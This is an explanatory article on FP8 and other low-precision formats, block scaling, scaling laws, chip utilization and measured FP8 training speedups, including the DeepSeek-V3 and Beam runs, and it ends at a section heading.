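# Low-precision number formats, the Mojo language and other efficiency gains, and their effect on AI progress

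## How computing power and efficiency turn into AI capability

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with text. Developers set the parameters by training, which can keep thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks. Running the finished model for users also takes chips for every answer. The chips are expensive and scarce, so developers try to do more computation with each one. Two of the main ways are to use shorter numbers, which a chip can multiply faster, and to write software that leaves the chip idle less of the time.

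FP8 (8-bit floating point) stores each number in 8 bits, half the 16 bits usually used in training large models. Recent AI chips can do about twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in a 16-bit format, but FP8 rounds numbers more coarsely. Mojo is a programming language from the company Modular, with a syntax close to that of Python, the language most AI researchers use. It is designed to let programmers write code that runs near a chip's full speed without learning a separate low-level language for each make of chip.

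### Matrix multiplication and the FLOP

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often whole words, and turns each into a list of several thousand numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, the chip multiplies the list by matrices, which are grids of parameters. To get each number of the output, it multiplies every entry in one row of the grid by the matching number in the list and adds up the products. Nearly all of a model's arithmetic consists of these multiplications and additions.

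A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, such as a multiplication or an addition, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived that figure in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by counting the operations in a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Their full count also includes a term for attention, the step that relates a token to the ones before it. They left that term out of their training estimates because it is small unless the text is very long compared with the width of the model.

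Training adds a backward pass. After each prediction, the training software works out in which direction to nudge every parameter to make the prediction better, and this takes about twice the arithmetic of the prediction itself. That brings the cost to 6N FLOP per token, and for a training text of D tokens the total compute C is

C ≈ 6ND

For example, Beam, a model from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. N is the smaller figure. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

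### From compute to loss, and from loss to capability

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The pretraining loss is the average of this value over every token in the test text. A token's loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 1.39 if the probability was 1/4, and 0 if it was 1.

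As developers use more compute, loss falls predictably, following a fitted formula called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 when the model size was well chosen for each compute budget. Doubling compute therefore cuts loss by about 3%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 11%.

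The version that most later work starts from is by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can guess the next word of a text with certainty. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, and B/D^β is the penalty for training it for a finite time on a finite sample of text. Both penalties shrink ever more slowly as N and D grow. This is why people in the field talk about compute in multiples. Each further reduction in the loss takes another doubling of compute, so adding a fixed number of chips each year lowers the loss by less and less.

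Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size (N) and training data (D). Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into a larger model, but the new fit implied that N and D should grow in roughly equal proportion. With a hundred times as much compute, the model should be ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text. To test this, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, and because it is a quarter of the size, it also needs about a quarter as much compute to run.

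*Chinchilla*'s formula describes its own data well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates from small training runs to large ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is best only for a fixed amount of training compute. A developer who expects many users will train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then takes less compute. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens for each parameter it uses per token, though the comparison is loose because Beam is a mixture-of-experts model.

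How well loss reflects capability is disputed. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI, and that most other techniques make use of what pretraining has already produced. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, supports this with the company's record of loss. But Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later stages of training improved the models greatly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025.

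The main stage after pretraining is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all. Loss is the best-studied link between compute and capability, but it leaves out a good part of how compute produces capability. This gap matters less for efficiency, because reinforcement learning consists of the same matrix multiplications as pretraining, so faster chips and shorter number formats can help there too.

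### Floating-point numbers

A chip stores each value in a fixed number of bits, each a 0 or a 1. The number format determines what value those bits represent, and the precision is the number of bits. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits called the exponent sets the rough size, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, hold the digits.

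BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training large models, has 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. Reading the exponent bits as a whole number e and the mantissa bits as a whole number m, the value of an ordinary BF16 number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

For example, 6.5 equals 4 × 1.625. The exponent encodes the 4, so e is 129, or 10000001 in binary. The mantissa encodes the 0.625, so m is 80, or 1010000. With a 0 for the plus sign, the sixteen bits are 0 10000001 1010000. The next larger number BF16 can represent has m = 81 and equals 6.53125, so a result of 6.51 rounds to 6.5.

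The gaps between BF16 numbers widen as the numbers grow, from 1/32 between 4 and 8 to 4 between 512 and 1,024, but the rounding error stays below about 0.4% of the number. More mantissa bits would narrow the gaps, and more exponent bits would extend the range, which already runs from about 10^−38 to 10^38. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, so its gaps are narrower but its largest number is only 65,504. Designers of shorter formats must make the same trade-off between precision and range with fewer bits.

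### The chain of factors

Five factors multiply together to give what a developer gets from a stock of chips:

effective compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s in the chosen format × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

The first four give physical compute, the number of FLOP the chips carry out for the model. Peak FLOP/s comes from the manufacturer's specification sheet and depends on the number format. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip of 2023, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) lists about 990 trillion operations per second for 16-bit floating point and about 1,980 trillion for 8-bit integers. Utilization is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves.

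Algorithmic efficiency is how much a method achieves per FLOP relative to an older baseline method, whose efficiency is set to 1. If a new training method reaches the same loss with half the compute, its compute multiplier is 2, and a 10^24 FLOP run using it counts as 2 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. OpenAI described such gains as "somewhat analogous to having more compute". A multiplier means little without its baseline, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is used for comparison.

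Number formats mainly affect peak FLOP/s, while programming languages affect utilization through kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, and compilers, which translate source code into instructions the chip can run. Both also affect other factors. Coarser rounding can leave a model with a higher loss after the same number of FLOP, which means lower algorithmic efficiency, and a faster format may reduce utilization because the rest of the system cannot keep up.

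Beam's pretraining run shows the whole chain with real numbers.

| Factor | Beam's pretraining run | What can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,144 Nvidia GPUs | More money or supply |
| Time | 21.9 days, 77% of it productive | Longer runs, faster recovery from faults |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 2,250 trillion in BF16 | Newer chips, lower precision |
| Utilization | 18% on average | Better kernels, compilers and scheduling |
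| Algorithmic efficiency | 1, if Beam is the baseline | Better model designs, data and training methods |

At full speed for all 21.9 days, those chips would have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Subtracting the unproductive time and unused speed leaves 3.6 × 10^24, within 10% of the 6ND estimate of 3.3 × 10^24. Training the model therefore used about an eighth of the chips' theoretical maximum. Some of the loss came from interruptions rather than kernels. The run had to recover 103 times, and typically took 34 minutes after a restart to return to 90% of its normal speed.

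A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to its useful output in training, as a comparison of Beam with an older run shows. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports utilization of 38% to 43%. At the top of that range, each chip delivered 430 trillion FLOP/s. Beam's chips, at their steady 21%, delivered about 470 trillion, which is only about a tenth more, although their peak was 2.3 times as high. Part of the reason is that Llama 3 uses all its parameters for every token, which suits the chips well, whereas a mixture of experts needs less arithmetic but involves smaller multiplications and more traffic between chips. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of the two chips, but it is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer AI progress from chip specifications.

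Utilization figures can also lead to double-counting the gains from lower precision. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, calculates utilization against the chip's BF16 peak. Suppose a run switches to FP8 and goes 1.5 times faster. Its utilization rises by half against the BF16 peak, but falls by a quarter against the FP8 peak, which is twice as high. Either measure, used consistently, gives a 1.5-fold gain, but combining the doubled peak with the higher utilization would wrongly give 3. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) proposes to avoid such confusion by counting useful compute per unit of energy.

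### Why memory often sets the speed

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. The parameters sit in memory beside the processor, and memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can travel between the two. *FiDO* (2022) states the resulting limit, the roofline model, in one line:

actual FLOP/s = the lesser of peak FLOP/s and (operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

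An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To use its full 16-bit arithmetic capacity, a program must do nearly 300 operations on each byte it fetches.

Generating text for a single user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format (Reddi, 2026, *MLSYSIM*), so it needs at least two H100s with 80 gigabytes each. For every new token, the chips must read all the parameters, which takes the pair about 21 milliseconds. The 140 billion FLOP of arithmetic would take them only 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would change almost nothing. Halving the bytes would nearly double the generation speed, so an 8-bit format can help even on a chip that has no faster 8-bit arithmetic.

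Operators can also serve many users at once, reading each parameter once and using it for all of them. Training reuses parameters on a larger scale, processing millions of tokens per step for a large model, so its big matrix multiplications can run much closer to the arithmetic limit. Other steps between these multiplications do little arithmetic on a lot of data, so memory bandwidth limits their speed even in training. One example is normalization, which rescales the numbers passing from layer to layer. The gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has been growing. In Epoch AI's data for 2010–2023, the peak speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only about every four.

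### Speeding up part of a job

A faster format speeds up the matrix multiplications and leaves much of the rest as it was. Suppose a share f of the running time goes into the part that becomes s times faster. If the old time was 1, the new time is (1 − f) for the part that stays the same plus f/s for the part that speeds up. The whole job runs faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the share of time that part takes. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of the time, doubling its speed makes the whole job 1.54 times faster, and quadrupling it makes the job 2.11 times faster. Infinitely fast multiplication would make the job 3.33 times faster. The second doubling helps less than the first because multiplication then takes only 54% of the running time.

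Better software can shorten the other 30% of the running time. If new kernels first halve that part, the same doubling of multiplication speed gives an overall speedup of 1.70 times instead of 1.54. Lower precision and better code therefore each increase the speedup from the other, and a figure for either one holds only for the system on which it was measured.

### One-off steps or continuing growth

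Each of these gains has a limit. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so a training run at 20% can improve by at most a factor of five. Going from 16 bits to 1 allows four halvings, assuming the model still works at 1 bit. Chinchilla's gain was also limited, because developers could correct the balance between parameters and data only once. The compute used to train frontier models doubles about every five months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a single doubling from a new format equals about five months of that growth.

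However, these steps have kept coming. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, then began to adopt 8-bit and 4-bit ones, and each new generation of chips creates a new gap between peak and delivered speed for programmers to close. Over a long period, regular steps look much like steady growth. Their effect on future AI progress depends on whether more steps of a similar size remain and how much of the past trend already consisted of them.

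## How 8-bit floating-point numbers work and why chips run them faster

An 8-bit format can represent at most 256 different numbers, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit format. One bit stores the sign, and the other seven are split between range and precision. No single split suits every kind of number that appears in training.

Engineers at Nvidia, Arm and Intel therefore proposed two formats, together called FP8. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) defines E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2, with 5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits.

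### E4M3 and E5M2

If e and m are the exponent and mantissa bits read as whole numbers, the value of an ordinary FP8 number is

E4M3: (−1)^sign × 2^(e − 7) × (1 + m/8)

E5M2: (−1)^sign × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/4)

When all the exponent bits are 0, a slightly different rule spaces the numbers evenly down to zero. These subnormal numbers extend the range a little, but they lose relative precision as they get smaller.

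| | E4M3 | E5M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest value | 448 | 57,344 |
| Smallest value with full precision | 2^−6, about 0.016 | 2^−14, about 0.00006 |
| Smallest nonzero value | 2^−9, about 0.002 | 2^−16, about 0.000015 |
| Worst rounding error at full precision | about 6% | about 11% |
| Infinity | no | yes |
| Mantissa patterns for "not a number" | 1 | 3 |

E5M2 follows IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic, which reserves bit patterns for infinity and for "not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0. E5M2 is FP16 with eight mantissa bits removed, so converting between them is easy. Under the same rules, the largest E4M3 value would be 240. Micikevicius and colleagues dropped infinity from E4M3 and kept a single mantissa pattern for "not a number", which freed seven more values, from 256 to 448. Some versions of FP8 lack this extension. *Training and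 inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (Perez, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company Graphcore, uses a 4-exponent-bit format whose largest value is 240.

Storing 0.28, which equals 2^−2 × 1.12, shows the difference in precision. In E4M3 the factor after the power of two can be 1, 1.125, 1.25 and so on, so 1.12 rounds to 1.125 and the stored value is 0.28125, with the bits 0 0101 001. In E5M2 the factor can only be 1, 1.25, 1.5 or 1.75. Since 1.12 is slightly nearer to 1 than to 1.25, the stored value is 0.25. The error is 0.4% in E4M3 and 11% in E5M2.

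Micikevicius and colleagues recommend E4M3 for weights, which are the parameters in a model's matrices, and for activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. They recommend E5M2 for gradients, which determine how far and in which direction training adjusts each weight. Gradients vary much more in size, and many are tiny. For example, a gradient of 0.0005 is about a quarter of the smallest nonzero number in E4M3, so it rounds to zero in that format, while E5M2 stores it as 0.000488.

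### Scaling factors

Software can also preserve that gradient in E4M3 by first multiplying it by 1,024. The result is 0.512, which E4M3 stores as 0.5. Dividing by 1,024 after the calculation gives 0.000488, the same value as in E5M2. The number 1,024 is a scaling factor, which moves values into the range the format covers. Scaling adds almost no overhead because one factor applies to a whole tensor, an array of numbers such as a layer's weight matrix.

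Software usually picks the factor from the tensor's largest magnitude, called amax. Perez and colleagues use the largest power of two that keeps amax within the format:

scaling factor = 2^k, where k = log2(largest value in the format / amax), rounded down

Suppose the largest gradient in a tensor is 0.02. The maximum E4M3 value is 448, and 448/0.02 is 22,400, so k is 14 and the scaling factor is 2^14, or 16,384. The largest gradient becomes about 328. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the multiplication itself adds no rounding error.

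Software can find amax by reading the tensor once for its largest value, then reading it again to convert it. Perez and colleagues warn that on chips with little fast memory, the extra read could cancel the speed gained from FP8. Delayed scaling avoids this read by estimating amax from the largest values in recent training steps. The estimate can be wrong, and any values that turn out too large for the format are set to its largest value. According to NVIDIA's *Floating-Point 8*, an introduction to FP8 training, a brief spike can also distort later estimates and may even make training diverge, meaning that the loss rises instead of falling.

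BF16 training needs none of this, because BF16's range is much wider. In FP8, a separate factor for each tensor can make a large difference. Micikevicius and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model in BF16, then rounded its numbers to E4M3 and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. When they rounded only the inputs to matrix multiplications, one setting for the whole model could match BF16. When they also rounded the values that each layer adds to the previous layer's output, no single setting was good enough, and one setting raised perplexity from 10.19 to 12.59. With factors chosen separately for each tensor, perplexity was 10.44.

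### One training step

FP8 training is mixed-precision training in which only the inputs to the large matrix multiplications have 8 bits. In the scheme of Perez and colleagues, a training step goes through each layer as follows.

1. The software multiplies the layer's weights and incoming activations by their scaling factors.
2. It casts both to 8 bits, rounding each number to the nearest value in the 4-exponent-bit format.
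3. The chip multiplies the 8-bit numbers in pairs and adds up the products in a higher precision.
4. The software divides the result by both scaling factors and passes it on in 16 bits.
5. In the backward pass, the software scales the gradients arriving from the next layer and casts them to E5M2. The chip multiplies them by the weights to get the gradients for the previous layer, and by the saved activations to get the gradients for the weights. The software then divides out the scaling factors again.
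6. The optimizer, the part of the software that changes the weights, applies the weight gradients to a higher-precision master copy. The software then makes a fresh 8-bit copy for the next step.

The three matrix multiplications in this list, one forward and two backward, account for nearly all of the 6N FLOP per token that training takes, so it makes sense to speed up only these.

The sums in step 3 need more than 8 bits because a running total soon becomes too large for small additions to change it. If you add up a long list of ones in E4M3, the total is correct up to 16, but the next number the format can represent is 18. Adding 1 gives 17, which is exactly halfway, and the usual rule for ties rounds it back to 16, so the total stays there. In E5M2 it would stick at 8. In Llama 2 7B, one of the models Perez and colleagues used, each output of a weight matrix is a sum of at least 4,096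 products.

Chips differ in how precisely they add FP8 products. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, keeps only about 13 or 14 bits after the binary point in these sums, according to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026). The developers of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, worked around this by moving the partial sums to 32-bit registers after every 128 elements. Measurements show that Blackwell, the next generation, keeps 25 bits for ordinary FP8.

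The steps between matrix multiplications, such as normalization, also stay in 16 or 32 bits. Memory bandwidth usually limits their speed, so faster 8-bit arithmetic would not help them much. The division in step 4 takes little time because the chip does it once per output, after thousands of multiplications.

Training keeps a master copy of the weights because each update is small compared with the weight it changes. For example, E4M3 can store a weight as 0.28125, and the next number up is 0.3125. If each training step adds 0.0001, the result rounds back to 0.28125 every time, and the weight never changes. Scaling does not help, because it enlarges the weight and the update together. A 32-bit master copy keeps each 0.0001. After 157 steps, the total passes the halfway point between the two numbers, and the 8-bit copy changes to 0.3125. Perez and colleagues used an FP16 master copy successfully,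 although FP16 would also lose an update this small.

Because of the master copy, FP8 does not halve the memory that training takes. The 8-bit weights come on top of the full-precision ones.

Micikevicius and colleagues tested their formats on 23 networks for images, translation and language. They simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs to FP8 values and doing the arithmetic in 16 bits, so the experiments measured accuracy but not speed. In five GPT-style models, from 126 million to 175 billion parameters, perplexity was 0.4–0.5% higher with FP8 than with 16-bit training. For the largest model, it was 6.68 with FP8 and 6.65 with 16-bit training, with the 16-bit run three-quarters complete. They attributed these differences to the normal variation between training runs. But FP8 did worse in all five models, and slightly worse in 12 of the 13 image models, so it seems more likely than not that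 FP8 slightly reduces accuracy.

### One scaling factor per tensor or one per block

A single scaling factor per tensor fails when a few values are far larger than the rest, because E4M3's largest value is only about 230,000 times its smallest positive value. Suppose one number in a tensor is 100 and all the others are close to 0.0001. To keep the 100 within E4M3's maximum of 448, the software can multiply by at most 4. The others then become about 0.0004, which rounds to zero.

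With block scaling, the software divides the tensor into short blocks of numbers, 32 per block in MXFP8, and gives each block its own scaling factor. The outlier now distorts only the other 31 numbers in its block. In the other blocks, the factor can be 2^22, which turns 0.0001 into about 419, within E4M3's range.

MXFP8 belongs to a family of microscaling, or MX, formats, which Rouhani, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning*, tested at 8, 6 and 4 bits. AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm developed the standard together, and it recommends 32-bit results for the sums, according to *MXDOTP* (2025). Version 1.1.0 came out in October 2026. Each block's factor is a power of two that takes up 8 bits, and *MXCode* (2026) gives a simple formula for the storage cost:

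bits per number = bits per element + bits per scaling factor / block size

For MXFP8 that is 8 + 8/32, or 8.25 bits. Blocks of 16 would fit the data more closely but would take 8.5.

Block scaling has changed the advice about gradients. Mishra, Stosic and colleagues (2025), in *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8*, recommend E4M3 for everything, including gradients. The 32 neighbouring numbers in a block usually span a much smaller range than a whole tensor, so the extra range of E5M2 is no longer needed and its coarser rounding only makes the numbers less accurate. In their tests, using E5M2 for gradients made little difference to a model with 843 million parameters but made one with 8 billion clearly worse. Micikevicius and Stosic worked on both this paper and the one that gave the original advice.

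The way a block's scale is rounded also affects accuracy. Suppose the largest number in a block is 500. The method in the first version of the MX standard leaves the block unscaled, and the 500 becomes 448, an error of 10%. Mishra and colleagues round the scale up instead, which halves every number in the block. The 500 becomes 250, which rounds to 256 and represents 512, an error of 2.4%. The standard's method caused problems in their training runs, and the new rounding removed them. With it, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and its perplexity stayed within 0.5% of a BF16 run throughout. They also simulated the format on older chips.

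Block scaling also lets more of the model run in 8 bits, which raises the overall speedup because a larger share of the running time benefits from the faster arithmetic. With one scaling factor per tensor, developers have often kept some layers in BF16. Mishra and colleagues used MXFP8 in every transformer layer, but kept attention, the input embeddings and the final output layer in higher precision.

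Scaling by block requires more bookkeeping. The blocks have to run in the direction in which the chip adds up the products, and the backward pass uses the same matrices transposed, with rows and columns swapped. Rounding a matrix and then transposing it gives different numbers from transposing it first, so the software has to make two 8-bit copies. Blackwell's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, apply the MXFP8 scaling factors themselves, but on Hopper the software has to apply block factors in separate instructions.

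### Why fewer bits give more operations per second

Shorter numbers need smaller multipliers. Multiplying two binary mantissas works like long multiplication on paper, with one single-bit product for each pair of digits. A BF16 mantissa has 8 digits and an E4M3 mantissa has 4, including the leading 1 that floating-point formats leave out, so the number of single-bit products falls from 64 to 16. A chip designer can therefore fit several 8-bit multipliers into the area of one 16-bit multiplier. The whole circuit shrinks by less than a factor of four because the sums still need wide registers and every unit needs wiring.

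The chip also has to move numbers from memory to the multipliers, and the same memory bandwidth delivers twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones. Moving fewer bits also saves energy. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives reduced data movement as one reason Google added 4-bit arithmetic to its newest training chip. Another reason is that larger pieces of a model fit in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units.

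On an H100, switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles both the peak arithmetic speed and the number of values memory can deliver per second. In either format, a program therefore has to do about 590 operations on each number it fetches to keep the arithmetic units busy. If FP8 doubled only the arithmetic speed, programs would have to reuse each number twice as often to benefit fully.

Shorter numbers also take up less memory. A 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two H100s in 16 bits but fits on one in FP8, with little memory left for anything else.

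### Peak speeds by format

Chip makers often advertise speeds with sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. It works only if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, which ordinary training does not produce. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8 with sparsity, and at half those speeds without it. Speeds with and without sparsity are easy to confuse. For example, Epoch AI puts the H100's speed in 8-bit integers at 59 times its speed in 32-bit floating point, but the speeds in its own table give a ratio of 30. The higher ratio matches the 8-bit speed with sparsity.

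The table gives peak speeds per chip without sparsity, in trillions of FLOP/s, from the makers' specifications. It covers Nvidia's H100, Blackwell chips and newest generation (Rubin), along with a rival chip that AMD launched in July 2026.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (Hopper) | 990 | 1,980 | none listed | 2.0 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.0 |
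| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 4.4 |
| AMD MI455X | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 | 4.0 |

The 4-bit column gives speeds for NVFP4 on Rubin and for MXFP4, the 4-bit MX format, on AMD's chip. A later Blackwell model, the B300, has the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds as the B200 but reaches 13,500 in 4 bits.

On the newest chips, going from 16 to 8 bits raises peak speed by more than the usual factor of two, because Nvidia and AMD have put most of the new arithmetic capacity into short formats. Rubin is only 1.8 times as fast as the B200 in BF16 but 3.9 times as fast in FP8, and its own FP8 peak is 4.4 times its BF16 peak. That full factor of 4.4 will be hard to get in practice because memory bandwidth has not kept up. At 19.2 trillion bytes per second, Rubin needs to do about 420 operations per number read from memory to reach its BF16 peak and about 910 to reach its FP8 peak.

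Some comparisons between chip generations use a figure with sparsity for one chip and without it for the other. Nvidia also lists Rubin at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s with sparsity for running models in NVFP4. Comparing that with the B200's 9,000 without sparsity gives a 5.6-fold gain, while comparing the two chips without sparsity gives 3.9. Nvidia projects that an eight-chip Rubin system will produce up to ten times as many tokens as a B200 system, but this projection also uses sparsity only for Rubin.

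Short formats have already contributed a good deal to the long-run growth in chip speed. Epoch AI finds that chips using tensor cores are on average about 6 times faster in TF32, 11 times faster in 16-bit floating point and 13 times faster in 8-bit integers than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. It attributes to tensor cores and shorter formats together about half of the improvement in peak performance since they were introduced. Most of the first factor of 6 probably comes from the tensor cores, since TF32 numbers still take up 32 bits in memory. But on the newest chips the choice of format matters more than it used to. A developer who moves from the B200 to Rubin and stays with BF16 gets less than half of the increase in peak speed that FP8 would give.

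## What training in 8-bit precision has delivered

FP8 doubles the peak speed of an H100 or a B200, but training runs gain much less. Most speedups developers have measured since 2025 are below 30%, and in one test FP8 was slower than BF16.

Amdahl's law explains part of the gap. It limits the speedup to 1.54 times if matrix multiplication takes 70% of a training step and becomes twice as fast, and even that assumes the conversion to 8 bits is free. In practice, scaling, rounding and making transposed copies all take time. If f is the share of the step that becomes s times faster, and the conversions take a share c of the old step time, the speedup is

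1/((1 − f) + f/s + c)

With c = 0.1, the speedup falls from 1.54 to 1.33. If the 8-bit multiplications are also only 1.5 times as fast as the 16-bit ones, it falls to 1.15.

### Where the doubling goes

In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) measured most of these terms in the Allen Institute for AI's training software. They tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer holds many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips in every layer.

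Tao and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them used per token, on four B300 chips in both BF16 and MXFP8. They kept the starting weights, data and routing identical. Training was about 21% faster in MXFP8 than in BF16. Frontier training compute doubles about every five months, so this speedup equals about six weeks of compute growth.

MXFP8 was meant to speed up matrix multiplication and the transfer of tokens between chips, which together took 65% of the kernel time in BF16. Halving that time would make the job 1.48 times faster, but conversions added back 10% of the original kernel time, which lowers the figure to 1.29. Most of the remaining shortfall arose because some of these operations sped up by much less than a factor of two. In the experts, for instance, the software still calculated the weight gradients in BF16, because the blocks were not arranged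 to suit that multiplication and the MXFP8 version was slower.

The gain also depends on the size of the multiplications. When Tao and colleagues moved only attention's weight matrices to MXFP8, the gain was modest, because the conversions used up part of the time saved. Nearly all of the 21% came from the larger multiplications outside attention and from sending tokens in 8 bits.

### DeepSeek-V3

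DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of FP8 training at full scale. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that no earlier open-source large model had used FP8 for training.

DeepSeek used FP8 for the multiplications that take most of the arithmetic and kept the more sensitive parts in longer formats.

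| Part of training | Format |
|---|---|
| Multiplications with weight matrices, forward and backward | FP8 (E4M3) |
| Tokens on their way to the experts | FP8 |
| Tokens on their way back | BF16 |
| Embeddings, output layer, router, normalization, attention | BF16 or 32-bit |
| Master weights and weight gradients | 32-bit |
| The optimizer's running averages | BF16 |

Each scaling factor covers only a small group of numbers, either a tile of 128 neighbouring activations from a single token or a 128-by-128 block of weights. When DeepSeek tried square blocks on the gradients of activations too, a 16-billion-parameter test model diverged. Unlike a tile, a square block puts 128 tokens under one factor, and DeepSeek suspects that a few tokens with very large gradients spoiled the precision of the others.

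The second problem was that Hopper chips add up FP8 products at low precision. In DeepSeek's test on sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's fix was to move the partial sums to 32-bit registers after every 128 products. The scaling factors also change every 128 numbers, so the software can apply them during the same move.

Hopper's tensor cores cannot apply the scaling factors, so the partial sums have to move to the chip's general-purpose cores for scaling and 32-bit addition, which takes time. DeepSeek hid part of the delay by having two groups of threads take turns, so that one multiplies while the other moves its sums. Zhao and colleagues still describe the overhead as large. They asked chip makers for more precise addition and for tensor cores that accept scaling factors directly, and they point to Blackwell as a chip with such cores.

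To check accuracy, DeepSeek trained two smaller models, with 16 billion and about 230 billion parameters, in both FP8 and BF16. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, a difference that DeepSeek attributes to normal variation between runs. That may be right, but if FP8 did raise the loss by 0.25%, making up the difference would take about 5% more compute on the curve that Kaplan and colleagues fitted.

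All stages of training together took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Zhao and colleagues estimate 250 billion FLOP per token, which gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. Each chip delivered about 385 trillion FLOP/s, or 39% of its BF16 peak and just under 20% of its FP8 peak. Counting attention more generously raises the BF16 figure to 44%.

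By comparison, Meta's chips delivered up to 430 trillion FLOP/s each when training Llama 3 in BF16. Slower links and the extra traffic of a mixture of experts reduced DeepSeek's throughput, so FP8 may still have helped. The size of any benefit is unknown because DeepSeek trained the full model only once, in FP8.

FP8 also cannot explain most of DeepSeek-V3's low training cost. The largest Llama 3 model needs 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3, because it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Even a full doubling of training speed from FP8 would be small compared with that difference.

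### Block scaling on Hopper and Blackwell

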